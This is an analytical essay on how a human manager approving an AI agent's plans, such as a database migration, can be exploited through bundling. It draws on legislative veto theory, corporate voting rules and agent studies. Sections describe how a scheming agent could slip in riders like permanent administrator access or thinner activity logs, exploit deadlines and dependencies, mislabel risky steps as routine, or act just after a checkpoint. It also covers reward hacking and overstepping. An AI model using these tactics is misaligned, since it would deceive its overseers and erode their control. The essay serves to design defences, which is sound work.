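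Heath tried replacing the perfect overseer in the camera task with a learned model that provided the approval. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, since an agent that usually fails at the task has had little chance to learn to cheat.

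Whether the lost ideas matter depends on how well someone can check the outcome. If a computer can verify a mathematical proof, an unexpected method does no harm, and rewarding the result makes sense. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists. Only part of the database move's outcome is easy to check. Software can confirm that the records match, but people may take months to discover that the agent left itself access it shouldn't have.

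Developers may still be reluctant to use MONA because it lowers the reward they measure, and they may not see the cheating it prevents. If they can see the cheating, they can try to correct the reward instead. Farquhar and colleagues recommended this, along with better monitoring, for the systems of early 2025. They thought MONA would become more useful as agents grew too capable for people to detect their cheating, or when even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable.

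A developer can also compromise by letting each reward reinforce a few earlier steps as well. In the camera task, this helped the agent succeed when the overseer's forecasts were poor, but letting rewards reinforce steps too far back made the agent cheat. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For the database move, that might mean scoring the copy and its check together if the manager can judge them as a pair, but scoring any request for new access on its own.

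## How an AI could choose its bundles under each rule

Training can reinforce a harmful step simply because it came with useful ones. An agent with its own aims that could predict the manager's answers would choose its bundles deliberately. The bargaining models imply that it would choose differently under each approval rule, but experiments with AI proposers have tested only small parts of this inference.

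### Loading a plan the manager needs

Suppose the database move is worth 10 to the manager and she can only approve or reject the whole plan. The agent can add items that reduce the plan's value to her by almost 10 in total and still expect her to approve it. Say there are three items it would add if it could.

| Addition | Cost to the manager | Worth to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent administrator access | 5 | 8 |
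| Less detailed activity logs | 4 | 5 |
| A larger computing budget | 3 | 4 |

Adding all three items would reduce the plan's value to her by 12, so she would reject it. The agent does best by adding only the access and the thinner logs, which are worth 13 to it and leave her with 1. If she could strike single items, she would remove both and keep the full 10.

This is ordinary hostage-taking. The political equivalent is a rider, an unpopular clause in a budget that is too important for the president to veto. The manager would see an item that the move doesn't seem to need. She can ask for the best plan without it, and an honest agent will either supply one or explain what would go wrong. She can also ask a second agent. If that agent offers a plan with no unneeded items that is worth 8 to her, the items the first agent adds can reduce the value of its plan to her by no more than 2.

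The agent may also hope that she overlooks an item. Let w be what completing the move is worth to the agent, g what the unwanted item is worth, and d the chance that she notices it. If she cancels the whole task whenever she notices, adding the item pays only when (1 − d)(w + g) > w, which means

g > wd / (1 − d).

With w at 10 and d at 60 percent, the item must be worth more than 15 to the agent to be worth trying. If she notices only 13.6 percent of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, that threshold falls to about 1.6.

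But if she just strikes the item and lets the rest go ahead, or sends the plan back for revision without penalty, the agent loses nothing by asking. This makes refusing easy for her, but it also removes the agent's reason to hold back. She could restore that reason by imposing consequences for a bad item, such as a closer review of the remaining steps or narrower permissions on the next task.

### Mixing unrelated issues

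Adding unrelated issues to a plan gives the agent more room to get what it wants approved, as it does for a legislature that writes an omnibus bill. If a panel reviews the plan by majority vote, the agent can also win votes by offering members side benefits. Ali and colleagues found that a proposer who can add money or local projects to its offers needs only three rounds to get its favourite outcome from a majority.

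Coding agents already mix purposes more than people do. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) that developers made with Claude Code in early 2025 with others by the same developers. In samples of accepted pull requests, 39.9 percent of those made with Claude Code had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2 percent of the developers' own. The most common mixtures combined a change with tests for it, which most reviewers would welcome, so a mixed bundle is weak evidence that an agent is acting strategically.

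It isn't even good evidence of excess. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) had two AI judges examine working code changes that were longer than a developer's solution, and the judges flagged work beyond the task in 50 to 65 percent of them. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) used a firmer test in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They took 7,660 successful attempts by 18 models, removed each block of changes in turn and reran the tests. On the larger of their two benchmarks, about 11 percent of an agent's code blocks were unnecessary on average, compared with nearly 14 percent of a developer's. A stricter check reversed the order, so agents may add slightly less unnecessary code than developers or slightly more.

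The unnecessary blocks still matter to a reviewer, because 89 percent of those that Goel and colleagues probed changed how the program behaved. When agents audited their own changes, they found only 36 percent of the unneeded code. Automatic removal, using only tests that the agent could see, found 67 percent, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and about one in nine of the trimmed programs no longer solved the task. Removing suspect items one at a time can therefore help a reviewer question a plan, but the trimmed plan needs a further check before it replaces the original.

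A manager can also compare the plan with its description. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) advises reviewers to be suspicious when a description seems too brief for the amount of code. It rated only 1.7 percent of agents' pull requests as highly inconsistent with their descriptions, but those took 3.5 times as long to merge.

### Waiting until rejection is expensive

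The manager will tolerate more unwanted items in an emergency, so an agent can gain by choosing when to submit its plan. For instance, it might wait until the day before the old server's support contract ends. Congress puts presidents in the same position as the manager when it passes a spending bill just before the government runs out of money.

A proposer may even benefit from an unnecessary deadline. Ali and colleagues point out that unlimited bargaining weakens an agenda setter, so the setter gains by inventing reasons to end it. That result also concerns majority votes, but a single approver has her own reason to distrust a deadline, because it may worsen her reversion point (the outcome if she rejects the proposal).

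The manager might notice that a plan arrived late even though the agent finished the preparatory work days earlier, or that she can't trace a deadline to anyone but the agent. She can ask for the plan well in advance, or pay for another month of support. Current models may not be good at this kind of timing. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had models bargain over job contracts with several terms, such as salary and holidays, and found that they adapted poorly to real deadlines.

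### Deciding what counts as an item

An AI that decides where one item ends and the next begins can undo item-by-item approval, just as a legislature can undo a line-item veto by putting the whole budget into one line. If the items are separable and both sides know what each is worth, the AI can get exactly what it would get under whole-plan approval. It can get at least that much by putting the whole plan into one request, and it can't get more, because any requests the overseer would accept one by one add up to a plan she would accept whole.

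Legislatures have used this power openly. In 1939 a committee of the New York legislature replaced nearly all the detailed items in the governor's budget with one sum for each department or division, according to the court record in *People v. Tremaine*.

Washington State let its governor veto whole sections of an ordinary bill but nothing smaller. In 1994 its legislature put 103 repeals of existing laws into one section. Governor Mike Lowry vetoed two of them anyway, and the state's supreme court upheld the vetoes. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *Washington State Legislature v. Lowry*, the court normally accepts how the legislature divides a bill into sections, but will intervene when the division is "a palpable attempt at dissimulation". The court refused to define manipulation more exactly because a definition would show drafters how to evade it. The Federalist Society's *Washington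 State Legislature v. Inslee* describes a later case in which the court deferred to the legislature's formatting and ruled against the governor.

A proposer can also gain by splitting a measure across several bills. The Wisconsin bill that put $0 into its literacy accounts was the last of three acts. The budget had already set aside the money, and another act had created the programmes. A lower court treated the three acts as one, warning that the legislature could otherwise "balkanize" an appropriation to keep it from the governor's partial veto. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Wis. State Legislature v. Wis. Dep't of Pub. Instruction* (2025) and looked at each bill alone.

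Environmental law has a test for this problem. A gas company upgraded one section of pipeline through four projects, and the federal regulator reviewed one of them without considering the other three. The D.C. Circuit (2014) held that the regulator had to consider all four together because they overlapped in time and were connected physically, functionally and financially. *Defining the Full Scope of the Federal "Action"*, a piece of federal guidance, likewise forbids agencies to divide a large action into smaller ones, and treats actions as connected when one justifies the other. Such a duty needs limits, and in 2025 the Supreme Court reversed another ruling in which the same court had required an agency to analyse a project's upstream and downstream harms, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2025).

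The manager could apply similar tests. A single request that serves two purposes probably contains two items, and several small requests that make sense only together are probably one item. Unlike a court, she can insist on a different grouping without showing that the agent meant to mislead her. It is safer still to let the software set the boundaries, as some products do by checking each command in a line separately.

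### Making items depend on each other

An agent that can't choose the boundaries between items may be able to make the items depend on each other. Suppose the move requires a copying step that works only after the agent has reduced the activity logs. If the manager strikes the change to the logs, she avoids a loss of 4 but gives up a move worth 10, so she leaves the change in. As under whole-plan approval, she will accept prerequisites as long as she loses less than 10 from them.

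State legislatures tie conditions to money for the same reason. In one of the bills in the Lowry case, a department could spend $171,000 of its $41.5 million only on a particular programme. The Washington court held that the governor could veto this condition, but that the department would then lose the $171,000 as well. A separate opinion in the Iowa case *Colton v. Branstad* argued that a condition the legislature expressly links to an appropriation is an integral part of it.

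The agent would defend an odd step to the manager by saying that later steps need it. She can have someone test the claim. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate agent splits a large code change into parts and checks that the program still runs after each. In the paper's example, a change adjusts how much a program logs and also switches its default storage. The storage switch takes two edits, which must stay together because the program crashes with only one of them. The logging edit can be made on its own.

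In one test, the system produced a working sequence for all 131 agent-written changes. With four other methods, between 21 and 37 percent of the sequences broke the program at some point. But "working" here means only that the program's tests can load, so a successful split doesn't show that each part does what the manager wants.

The test can expose a false claim of dependence, but it can't reveal that the agent created a real dependence on purpose. If the agent writes its copying script to require administrator access, the test will confirm that the script fails without it. The manager should therefore ask for the best plan without administrator access, which may use a different script, instead of asking whether the current plan would work without it.

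### Choosing the order

An early approval can worsen the manager's reversion point by accident, as when the website was taken offline in the earlier example, but an agent could also plan this. Suppose its first step is to cancel the contract for the old server, which would leave her 6 worse off if the move then stopped. The agent can then tie all three of its additions to the last step. The additions lower the move's value to her by 12, from 10 to −2, but she approves because −2 is better than −6.

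She would have rejected the whole plan if she had seen it at the beginning. A manager who expects the trick can therefore defeat it by refusing to cancel the contract first.

Weapons programmes are the closest political example. Spinney (1990) criticised the "power games" of the Pentagon and Congress, and Defense and the National Interest's *Defense Power Games* explains two of them. Front loading means understating a weapon's full cost to get the programme started. Political engineering means spreading its contracts across many congressional districts, so that cancelling the programme later would hurt many members of Congress.

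Warning signs for the manager include an early step that is hard to undo and terms that get worse after that step is done. Before approving anything, she can ask the agent what she would have if she stopped after each step. She can also treat any later change in the terms as a new plan, and make sure she could still finish the job with a different agent.

### Asking for things in order to be refused

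In the bargaining models, including an item that the manager is certain to strike achieves nothing, because she judges every other item by its own value. People are less consistent, and refusing a large request can make them more likely to agree to a smaller one. Psychologists call the tactic of making the large request first the door-in-the-face technique. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in the original experiment, by Robert Cialdini and colleagues in 1975, half the people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, more than when the experimenters asked for it directly.

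An agent could exploit this by adding extravagant items to make the others look moderate. Legislators also propose projects that they expect to lose, though in Indridason's model they do so to claim credit. The manager might notice that the agent never defends the items she refuses and that no later step needs them. She can judge each request as if it had arrived alone and, after refusing an item, still ask why the agent wanted it. The tactic can backfire, since negotiators who detect it trust the other side less.

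### What experiments with AI proposers have found

The closest experiment to the agenda-setter model suggests that some AI models are poor strategists. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, play the representatives of three groups, each told to get the most for its own group. One representative publicly requested a plan, another chose a single offer from a menu of four, and all three voted on it. If anyone voted no, every group received a fallback payoff. In one game, the payoffs were:

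| Plan | Proposer | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The agenda-setter model predicts that the proposer will offer the other compromise, which is the proposer's best option among the plans everyone prefers to the fallback. Instead, the proposer asked for 77, the requesting group vetoed the offer, and the proposer got 41.

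In each of the experiment's 60 games, two copies of the proposer faced the same choice, but only one saw how many groups would gain from each plan. The copy without that count offered a plan that benefited everyone in only 6 games, and the copy with it did so in 31. Picking at random would have done so in about 30. The requesting group vetoed all 83 offers that would have harmed it, and the other 37 passed. Only 16 of the 120 offers matched the agenda-setter model's prediction.

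In an earlier part of the study, the model GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, with two versions of each. When two votes out of three were enough, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each harmed one group. When all three had to agree, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. The veto protected each group from harm but also left most of the possible gains unrealised. Both models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may predict a veto more accurately.

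When an AI works for the person who reviews its proposals, that review can reduce the gains. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. In one version, an AI adviser recommended each move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. Trades that began with the adviser's help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that players devised themselves. Yet players often overrode the advice. More players preferred the adviser (44 percent) than an AI that acted without asking (19 percent). Groups seemed to gain more overall from the AI that acted alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

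A model may also lie less when it bargains over several issues at once. In *PieArena* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini-high lied in 6.4 percent of cases when several issues were open and in 46.8 percent when price was the only issue. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 23.3 and 50.4 percent. A likely reason is that negotiators who discuss only price have few arguments besides claims about costs or rival offers, which are hard to check. The two kinds of negotiation used different scenarios, so these results don't show that whole-plan approval makes agents honest.

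Models can sway an AI reviewer too. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed models to influence a reviewer, and every model they tested got it to approve single proposals that it would otherwise have rejected. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studies a setting closer to a package veto, in which five parties propose complete deals on five issues.

None of these experiments tested bundling itself. Fuad Ali's proposer chose from a fixed menu and couldn't add, join or split items, and no study compared approving a package with approving its parts.

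### Whether a model needs aims of its own

A sceptic can object that current models have no stable aims to bargain for. The models in these experiments pursued whatever goal their instructions gave them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 2,160 negotiations between buyers and suppliers, conducted with nine models. It warns against reading the results as "intrinsic bargaining bias", because they depend on the prompts.

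Agents do add things that nobody requested. *SNARE* (2026) set traps in harmless tasks, and about one in five led to an unauthorised action. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) made about 7,500 runs across 500 scenarios. According to a summary in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code never overstepped when a sentence in the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but did so 17.1 percent of the time without that sentence. The overstepping looks more like a mistake about the limits of the task than a hidden aim.

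The sceptic may be right about the models, but selection can still produce the bundles. Suppose a cloud provider earns 10 from each completed move and 1 more if the plan includes a monitoring subscription. If customers approve 95 percent of plans without the subscription and 93 percent of plans with it, the provider averages 9.5 per proposed plan without it and 10.2 with it. A provider that tests both versions will keep the subscription, even if neither the model nor any employee set out to exploit the customer. Training can select in much the same way. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) rewarded a model for its results in negotiations and presents logrolling as one of the strategies the model learned.

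The aims may also belong to someone else. If the provider tells its agent to favour the provider's own services, the manager faces a proposer with stable interests, even if the agent has no aims of its own. Her veto then works much as it would against a legislature.

Developers could look for the difference by giving an agent the same task with and without an urgent deadline, or with and without a rival plan. An agent that exploits its position should add more unwanted items when rejecting its plan could mean missing the deadline, and fewer when the manager has a rival plan to choose. An agent that misjudges the task should add about the same number each time. If the unwanted items serve a company's interests, their number may not vary with the deadline either, but they should keep favouring the same company.

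## Rules between the whole and the item

A manager can limit what an agent combines in one request without reviewing every command herself. Most rules of this kind have been used in legislatures, companies or software, and that record shows where they fail. The alternating item veto is an exception, as it seems to exist only in theory.

### One subject per bill

In 98 BC the Romans banned laws made up of unrelated provisions, because lawmakers had learned to pass an unpopular measure by attaching it to a popular one. By 1959, 43 American states had some version of this single-subject rule. *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (Gilbert, 2006) traces the rule's history and concludes that nobody can define "subject".

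Under Nebraska's constitution, which is typical, a bill may contain only one subject, and its title must express that subject clearly. States had their own reasons for regulating titles. In 1795, for example, Georgia's legislature transferred vast areas of public land to private companies through a bill whose title mentioned only the payment of state troops.

The single-subject rule partly fills a gap in the item veto, which usually applies only to spending bills. Many states exempt spending bills from the rule, so governors can veto individual items in budgets, while courts enforce the rule on other laws.

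Any two measures share a subject if someone describes the subject broadly enough. For example, tort law, biology, medicine and surgery all belong to "university education", but not all of them belong to "medical education". Illinois courts look for a "natural and logical connection" between provisions, Oregon courts look for a unifying principle, and Minnesota courts look for provisions that are "germane" to one subject. Gilbert finds that these tests give judges little guidance. In 2004 a Louisiana court struck down a constitutional amendment that 78 percent of voters had just approved, ruling that banning gay marriage and banning civil unions were two subjects. The state's supreme court reversed the decision.

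Gilbert's database search found 8,787 cases, including 1,010 from 2000 to 2005. Some only mention the rule, but he read all 248 results from three states and found that the court had ruled on the question in 210. Challenges succeeded 22 percent of the time in Nevada, 14 percent in South Carolina and 7 percent in Utah.

A vague rule can also let judges' political preferences influence their decisions. *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (2011) reports that this influence is much stronger when judges enforce the rule aggressively, and attributes this to the lack of neutral principles, not to deliberate bias. A later review, *The Single-Subject Rule*, still finds no clear and consistent definition.

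Gilbert proposes that courts ask how each provision in a bill got its votes, and stop asking whether the provisions are related. He would allow logrolls, in which legislators promise to support one another's projects. A rider, by contrast, gets through because a committee attaches it to a popular bill and offers the rider's opponents nothing. Judges would ask whether a majority would pass each part of the bill separately if all legislators kept their promises, a test that riders fail. Judges would have to guess at legislators' preferences, but he thinks they could usually make an educated guess.

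The manager could ask a similar question about the agent's request to keep administrator access. If the agent offers a detailed record of its changes only in exchange for the access, the two items are a trade. If she would grant the access only because she needs the database move, the access is a rider.

Cooter and Gilbert suggest another test, for ballot measures. A court would ask whether voters' support for one part depends on whether the other part becomes law. If it does, the two parts may go to a single vote; otherwise they need separate votes. For the database plan, one request could cover both the copy and the deletion that depends on it, but the agent should ask about the unused accounts separately. This test is more useful than a list of topics, but the agent has to predict what the manager thinks. It would also permit a very large bundle if the agent had designed its steps to depend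 on one another.

Courts also disagree about what to do when a bill breaks the rule. Some strike down only the offending provision, which does less damage but barely deters riders. Others strike down the whole law, which can have serious side effects. For example, the Illinois Supreme Court dismissed a gunrunning charge because the law behind it was part of a bill that covered too many subjects. A manager can reject an agent's whole plan with less disruption, because the agent can quickly write a new one.

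### A separate vote on each matter

Company managers can bundle proposals to shareholders, much as legislatures bundle items in the bills they send to governors. In the 1980s some companies asked shareholders to approve a small immediate dividend together with a change in voting rights that gave managers control of the company, and shareholders generally accepted.

In 1992 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, required companies to give shareholders a vote on each separate matter. Cox, Ferri and colleagues (2016) explain in *Quieting the Shareholders' Voice* that the SEC wanted both to stop companies from forcing shareholders to accept a package and to let shareholders tell the board what they thought of each proposal. An item veto has the second benefit too, because the proposer learns more from the refusal of one item than from a refusal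 of the whole.

Greenlight Capital, a hedge fund, used the rule to win a case against Apple in 2013. Apple had put four changes to its charter into one vote. One of them would have removed the board's power to issue a type of share that Greenlight wanted. Apple argued that the changes favoured shareholders, but the court held that shareholders were entitled to judge each one for themselves. The court would have allowed Apple to combine purely technical changes. Cox and colleagues object to that exception because it lets managers decide what counts as technical.

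A study of 1,349 proposals that managers put to shareholders over ten years found that 28.8 percent combined at least two different matters. In nearly 80 percent of those bundles, two or more of the matters were important to shareholders. On the narrowest definition of bundling, which requires an important item that reduces shareholders' rights, 6.2 percent of the proposals were bundled. The SEC had therefore not stopped bundling, although how often companies broke its rule depends on the definition.

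One reason is that the firms that advise investors how to vote often judge a bundle by its overall effect. In 2011 Life Technologies asked for a single vote on three changes. One made directors more accountable, another restricted where shareholders could sue, and the last concerned a class of shares the company might use to resist a takeover. The advisory firm ISS liked only the first change but recommended voting for the whole proposal, and just 0.7 percent of the votes were against it. An AI reviewer could make the same mistake if it were told to approve any request that did more good than harm.

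The rule also has a large loophole, because a company may hold two votes but make each change conditional on the other. Suppose a shareholder values one change at 5 and another at −2. If neither can take effect alone, she has to vote for both to get the net gain of 3, just as she would with a single vote. The board then learns nothing from her votes about what she thinks of the second change. She can at least see the condition, though, and ask the company to justify it. An agent could likewise be required to declare which of its requests depend on others, which would give the manager a list of claims to test.

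### Plans that people can edit in part

A designer can make it easier to object to one part of a plan instead of restricting what the plan may contain. Ordinary plan modes let a reviewer do this by typing a reply, but she has to explain which part she means and then check whether the agent understood.

For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans. Six skimmed the plans, limited their review time or passed them through, and five had accepted plans that they didn't fully understand. The researchers then built Waypoint, an extension for the code editor VS Code.

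Waypoint's agent writes the plan in a fixed format. It lists its assumptions and says whether each one rests on something it saw in the code, an outside source, a test it will run later or nothing. For important decisions, it names the alternatives it rejected. Each phase ends with conditions the work must meet. The technical detail is in a folded section that the reviewer has to open. She can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or decision, edit the text, and add or remove conditions. She then either accepts the plan or sends all her feedback in one batch for a new version.

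Anything the reviewer doesn't reject counts as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this default so that people wouldn't click through a long series of confirmations. The rule works like a governor's item veto, except that the proposer revises the plan to accommodate the reviewer's objection before anything takes effect.

Sixteen people with software experience each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help.

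| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of giving feedback on a specific part (out of 5) | 2.86 | 4.71 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Average time reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Participants' requirements that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

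Reported workload did not differ significantly, even though reviewing took more than twice as long. Participants asked for new versions 21 times with each system. With Waypoint, they made more comments per round, and fewer of them were about how the plan was presented.

The agent's better record of following participants' requirements may be the most valuable result, but the comparison is uneven. Six of the seven failures in the ordinary mode involved planned tests, final checks or working in small stages, and Waypoint specifically instructs its agent to record evidence of such steps. All 32 programs passed the researchers' own tests, including one that lacked the planned web and mobile changes, so a test of the finished product can miss work that was planned but never done.

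Participants were more ready to authorise Waypoint's plans, but they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. That is worrying because people in earlier experiments grew more confident in wrong answers when a display looked well organised. The difference in readiness is less certain than the difference in feedback, because the sample was small and there were many questions. The researchers planted no harmful steps, so the study doesn't show whether Waypoint helps people notice one.

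Partial editing might also damage good plans, as it did in He and colleagues' experiment. Waypoint's participants made 56 comments and only two direct edits to the text. Commenting may reduce the risk because it leaves the rewriting to the agent, which can point out a consequence that the reviewer overlooked.

### How often to stop for a check

With checkpoints, the agent completes several steps before a person reviews them together. Checking too often wastes the reviewer's time, but waiting too long lets an early mistake spoil more of the work.

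In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how people deal with such mistakes by watching eight participants supervise agents on five tasks each. When the result looked wrong, participants usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

The researchers turned this pattern into a model. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next checkpoint is at step j. If checking, inspecting and redoing take the same time at every step, the expected time that checks and repairs will still take is

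T(i, j) = c + P·V(j) + Σₘ Qₘ·[d(m − i) + r(j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)].

Here c is the time a check takes, and P is the chance that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right. Qₘ is the chance that the first error is at step m. In that case, the user inspects m − i steps at d seconds each, and the agent redoes the steps from m to j at r seconds each. V(k) is the shortest expected time remaining once the user has verified step k. The last term is V(m − 1) because the redone steps may contain new errors. The software starts from the final check and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each position.

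A simpler formula gives a feel for the answer. Let c be the time a check takes, p the chance of an error at each step and t the time per step. If the user checks every n steps, the checks cost c/n per step. An error wastes about half an interval of work, or nt/2, so errors cost about pnt/2 per step. The total is lowest when

n = √(2c/(pt)).

With a 30-second check, a 2 percent error rate and 10-second steps, n is √300, or about 17 steps. Checks and wasted work then add about 3.5 seconds per step, compared with about 30 seconds if she checked every step. The exact number matters little, since checking every 10 steps or every 30 would add about 4 seconds per step. If the error rate were four times as high, she should check about twice as often.

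This formula assumes that every check finds the error. In the study of eight people, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials. Suppose a check finds an existing error with probability s, and each new check is an independent chance to find it. The best spacing becomes

n = √(c/(pt(1/s − 1/2))).

If s is 60 percent, she should check about every 11 steps instead of every 17. If it is 13.6 percent, she should check about every 5. But more checks could worsen approval fatigue. Someone who misunderstood a step the first time may misunderstand it again, so the checks aren't really independent.

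Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people and simulated agents on online shopping, image editing and cooking game tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each participant did some tasks with checkpoints placed by the model and similar tasks with a single check at the end. Checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54 percent, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81 percent of participants preferred them.

The benefit came almost entirely from catching early errors. Checkpoints saved about 29 percent of the time when the error occurred near the start and 2 percent when it occurred in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it occurred near the end. The comparison seems to include only tasks in which the agent made a mistake, because each participant's one error-free task had no counterpart. At the accuracy rates in the study, about a third of tasks would have no errors, and extra checks could only add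 time to those. The saving in ordinary use would therefore be smaller, especially with a more accurate agent. Zhou and colleagues compared other checkpoint schedules, but only in simulations.

Time is the only measure of harm in the model, so a deleted database is handled the same way as a misplaced item in a shopping basket. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The model is also limited to accidental errors. If an agent had its own aims and knew the schedule, it could do something irreversible just after one checkpoint, and the manager wouldn't find out until the next.

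### Asking only about risky actions

A manager can also decide whether to review an action by considering how much harm it could do. Let q be the chance that she ought to refuse the action, s the chance that she would notice this, and L the loss if it went ahead. Asking for her approval is worthwhile if qsL is greater than the cost of her time.

For example, suppose a file edit has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, she would notice the mistake 60 percent of the time, and it would cost $5 to correct. Asking her saves an average of 6 cents, but a 30-second check costs 50 cents if her time is worth $60 an hour, so the agent shouldn't ask. Suppose instead that a deletion has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong but would destroy $200,000 worth of data. Even if she would notice only half the time, asking saves an average of $100, so the agent should ask.

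This approach has wide support. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that people can't approve every action in long tasks, and recommend matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Their report is a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They cite a framework from Singapore's government with four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set.

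Companies have built similar systems. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm an action or hand over control so the person can change its details. These examples are not evidence that the designs prevent harm.

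For the database move, risk-based approval might look like this:

| Step | Possible harm | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Make a backup and create the new database | Small extra cost | Goes ahead |
| Copy the records | Customer data could reach the wrong place | Asks her to confirm the provider and country |
| Check that the databases match | A faulty check could miss lost records | Goes ahead and shows the result |
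| Redirect the website | The site could fail until someone reverses the change | Tells her and keeps the old address ready |
| Close forty unused accounts | Some staff could lose access for a while | Goes ahead but keeps the accounts recoverable |
| Delete the old database | Permanent loss of data | Always asks |

She answers two requests instead of dozens. But somebody has to judge the risks correctly, and an agent trying to avoid scrutiny could describe a dangerous step as routine. It is safer to have software outside the agent identify deletions, payments and new permissions.

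Small risks can also add up. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found no system that limits the total information an agent gathers to what its task requires. An agent could look up a thousand customers' details one at a time, and each request would look harmless. A manager could limit the total, such as the number of records or the amount of money, and have the agent stop when it reaches the limit.

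Bengio and colleagues also recommend relaxing approval as an agent shows that it is reliable. This works well for frequent, reversible actions, where a thousand past successes are some evidence of how the agent will act next. The case is weaker for rare, irreversible actions, because an agent may have edited thousands of files without ever having to decide whether to delete a live database. An agent with hidden aims would also have reason to behave well until the checks were gone.

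### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. People must be able to monitor such a system, override its output and interrupt it. Oversight must also suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

The article doesn't specify whether a person should approve a whole plan or each action. The act prescribes results, not designs, as Surapani and colleagues point out. One exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, which amounts to item-by-item approval by a small panel.

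Most office agents probably fall outside Article 14, which covers high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, and the fields listed in the act include employment, education and critical infrastructure. Even in those fields, the act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks unless the system profiles people. An agent that moves a shop's customer database would usually not be high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants could be.

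When the EU adopted the act in 2024, it set Article 14 to begin applying to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for the listed fields and August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### People judge plans, software checks actions

Another compromise is for a person to approve the plan and software to check each action against it. The manager decides whether to delete the old database, and the software confirms that the agent is deleting that database and not the new one. Claude Code already works roughly this way when someone approves a plan and lets the agent continue in auto mode.

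Two separate findings support this division. People can notice when a plan leaves something out, and Anthropic's classifier caught most plainly dangerous commands. The combination could still fail if people approve plans carelessly or if the software can't determine what the plan permits.

Surapani and colleagues argue that the software should be independent of the agent and able to block an action before it happens. A sentence in the agent's instructions isn't enough, since a malicious web page or email may cause the agent to ignore it. Independent software can easily enforce a rule such as "write only to this database". Turning "tidy up the old accounts" into a rule that a computer can check is much harder. A record that the manager approved the plan doesn't prove that she understood or intended every action the agent later took under it.

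One remedy is for the agent to present the plan together with the exact permissions it needs, including which databases it may change and which accounts it may close. The manager approves both, and any action outside the permissions counts as a change of plan that needs her approval. This makes the plan longer, and an agent might request wider permissions than it needs to avoid asking again. The software could list the permissions the agent never used and remove them from the next plan.

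### Limits on how often an agent can call something urgent

If urgent requests get faster answers, an agent has an incentive to call every request urgent. Jackson and Sonnenschein found a general way to reduce such exaggeration without using money in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007). They link many similar decisions and limit how often a person may report each kind of preference, based on how often that preference normally occurs.

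Suppose about 10 percent of an agent's requests are urgent, and it must label exactly 10 of every 100 requests as urgent. A fast answer is worth 5 to the agent for an urgent request and 1 for an ordinary one. If it labels an ordinary request as urgent in place of an urgent one, it gains 1 and loses 5, so it does best by saving its labels for the requests it considers most urgent.

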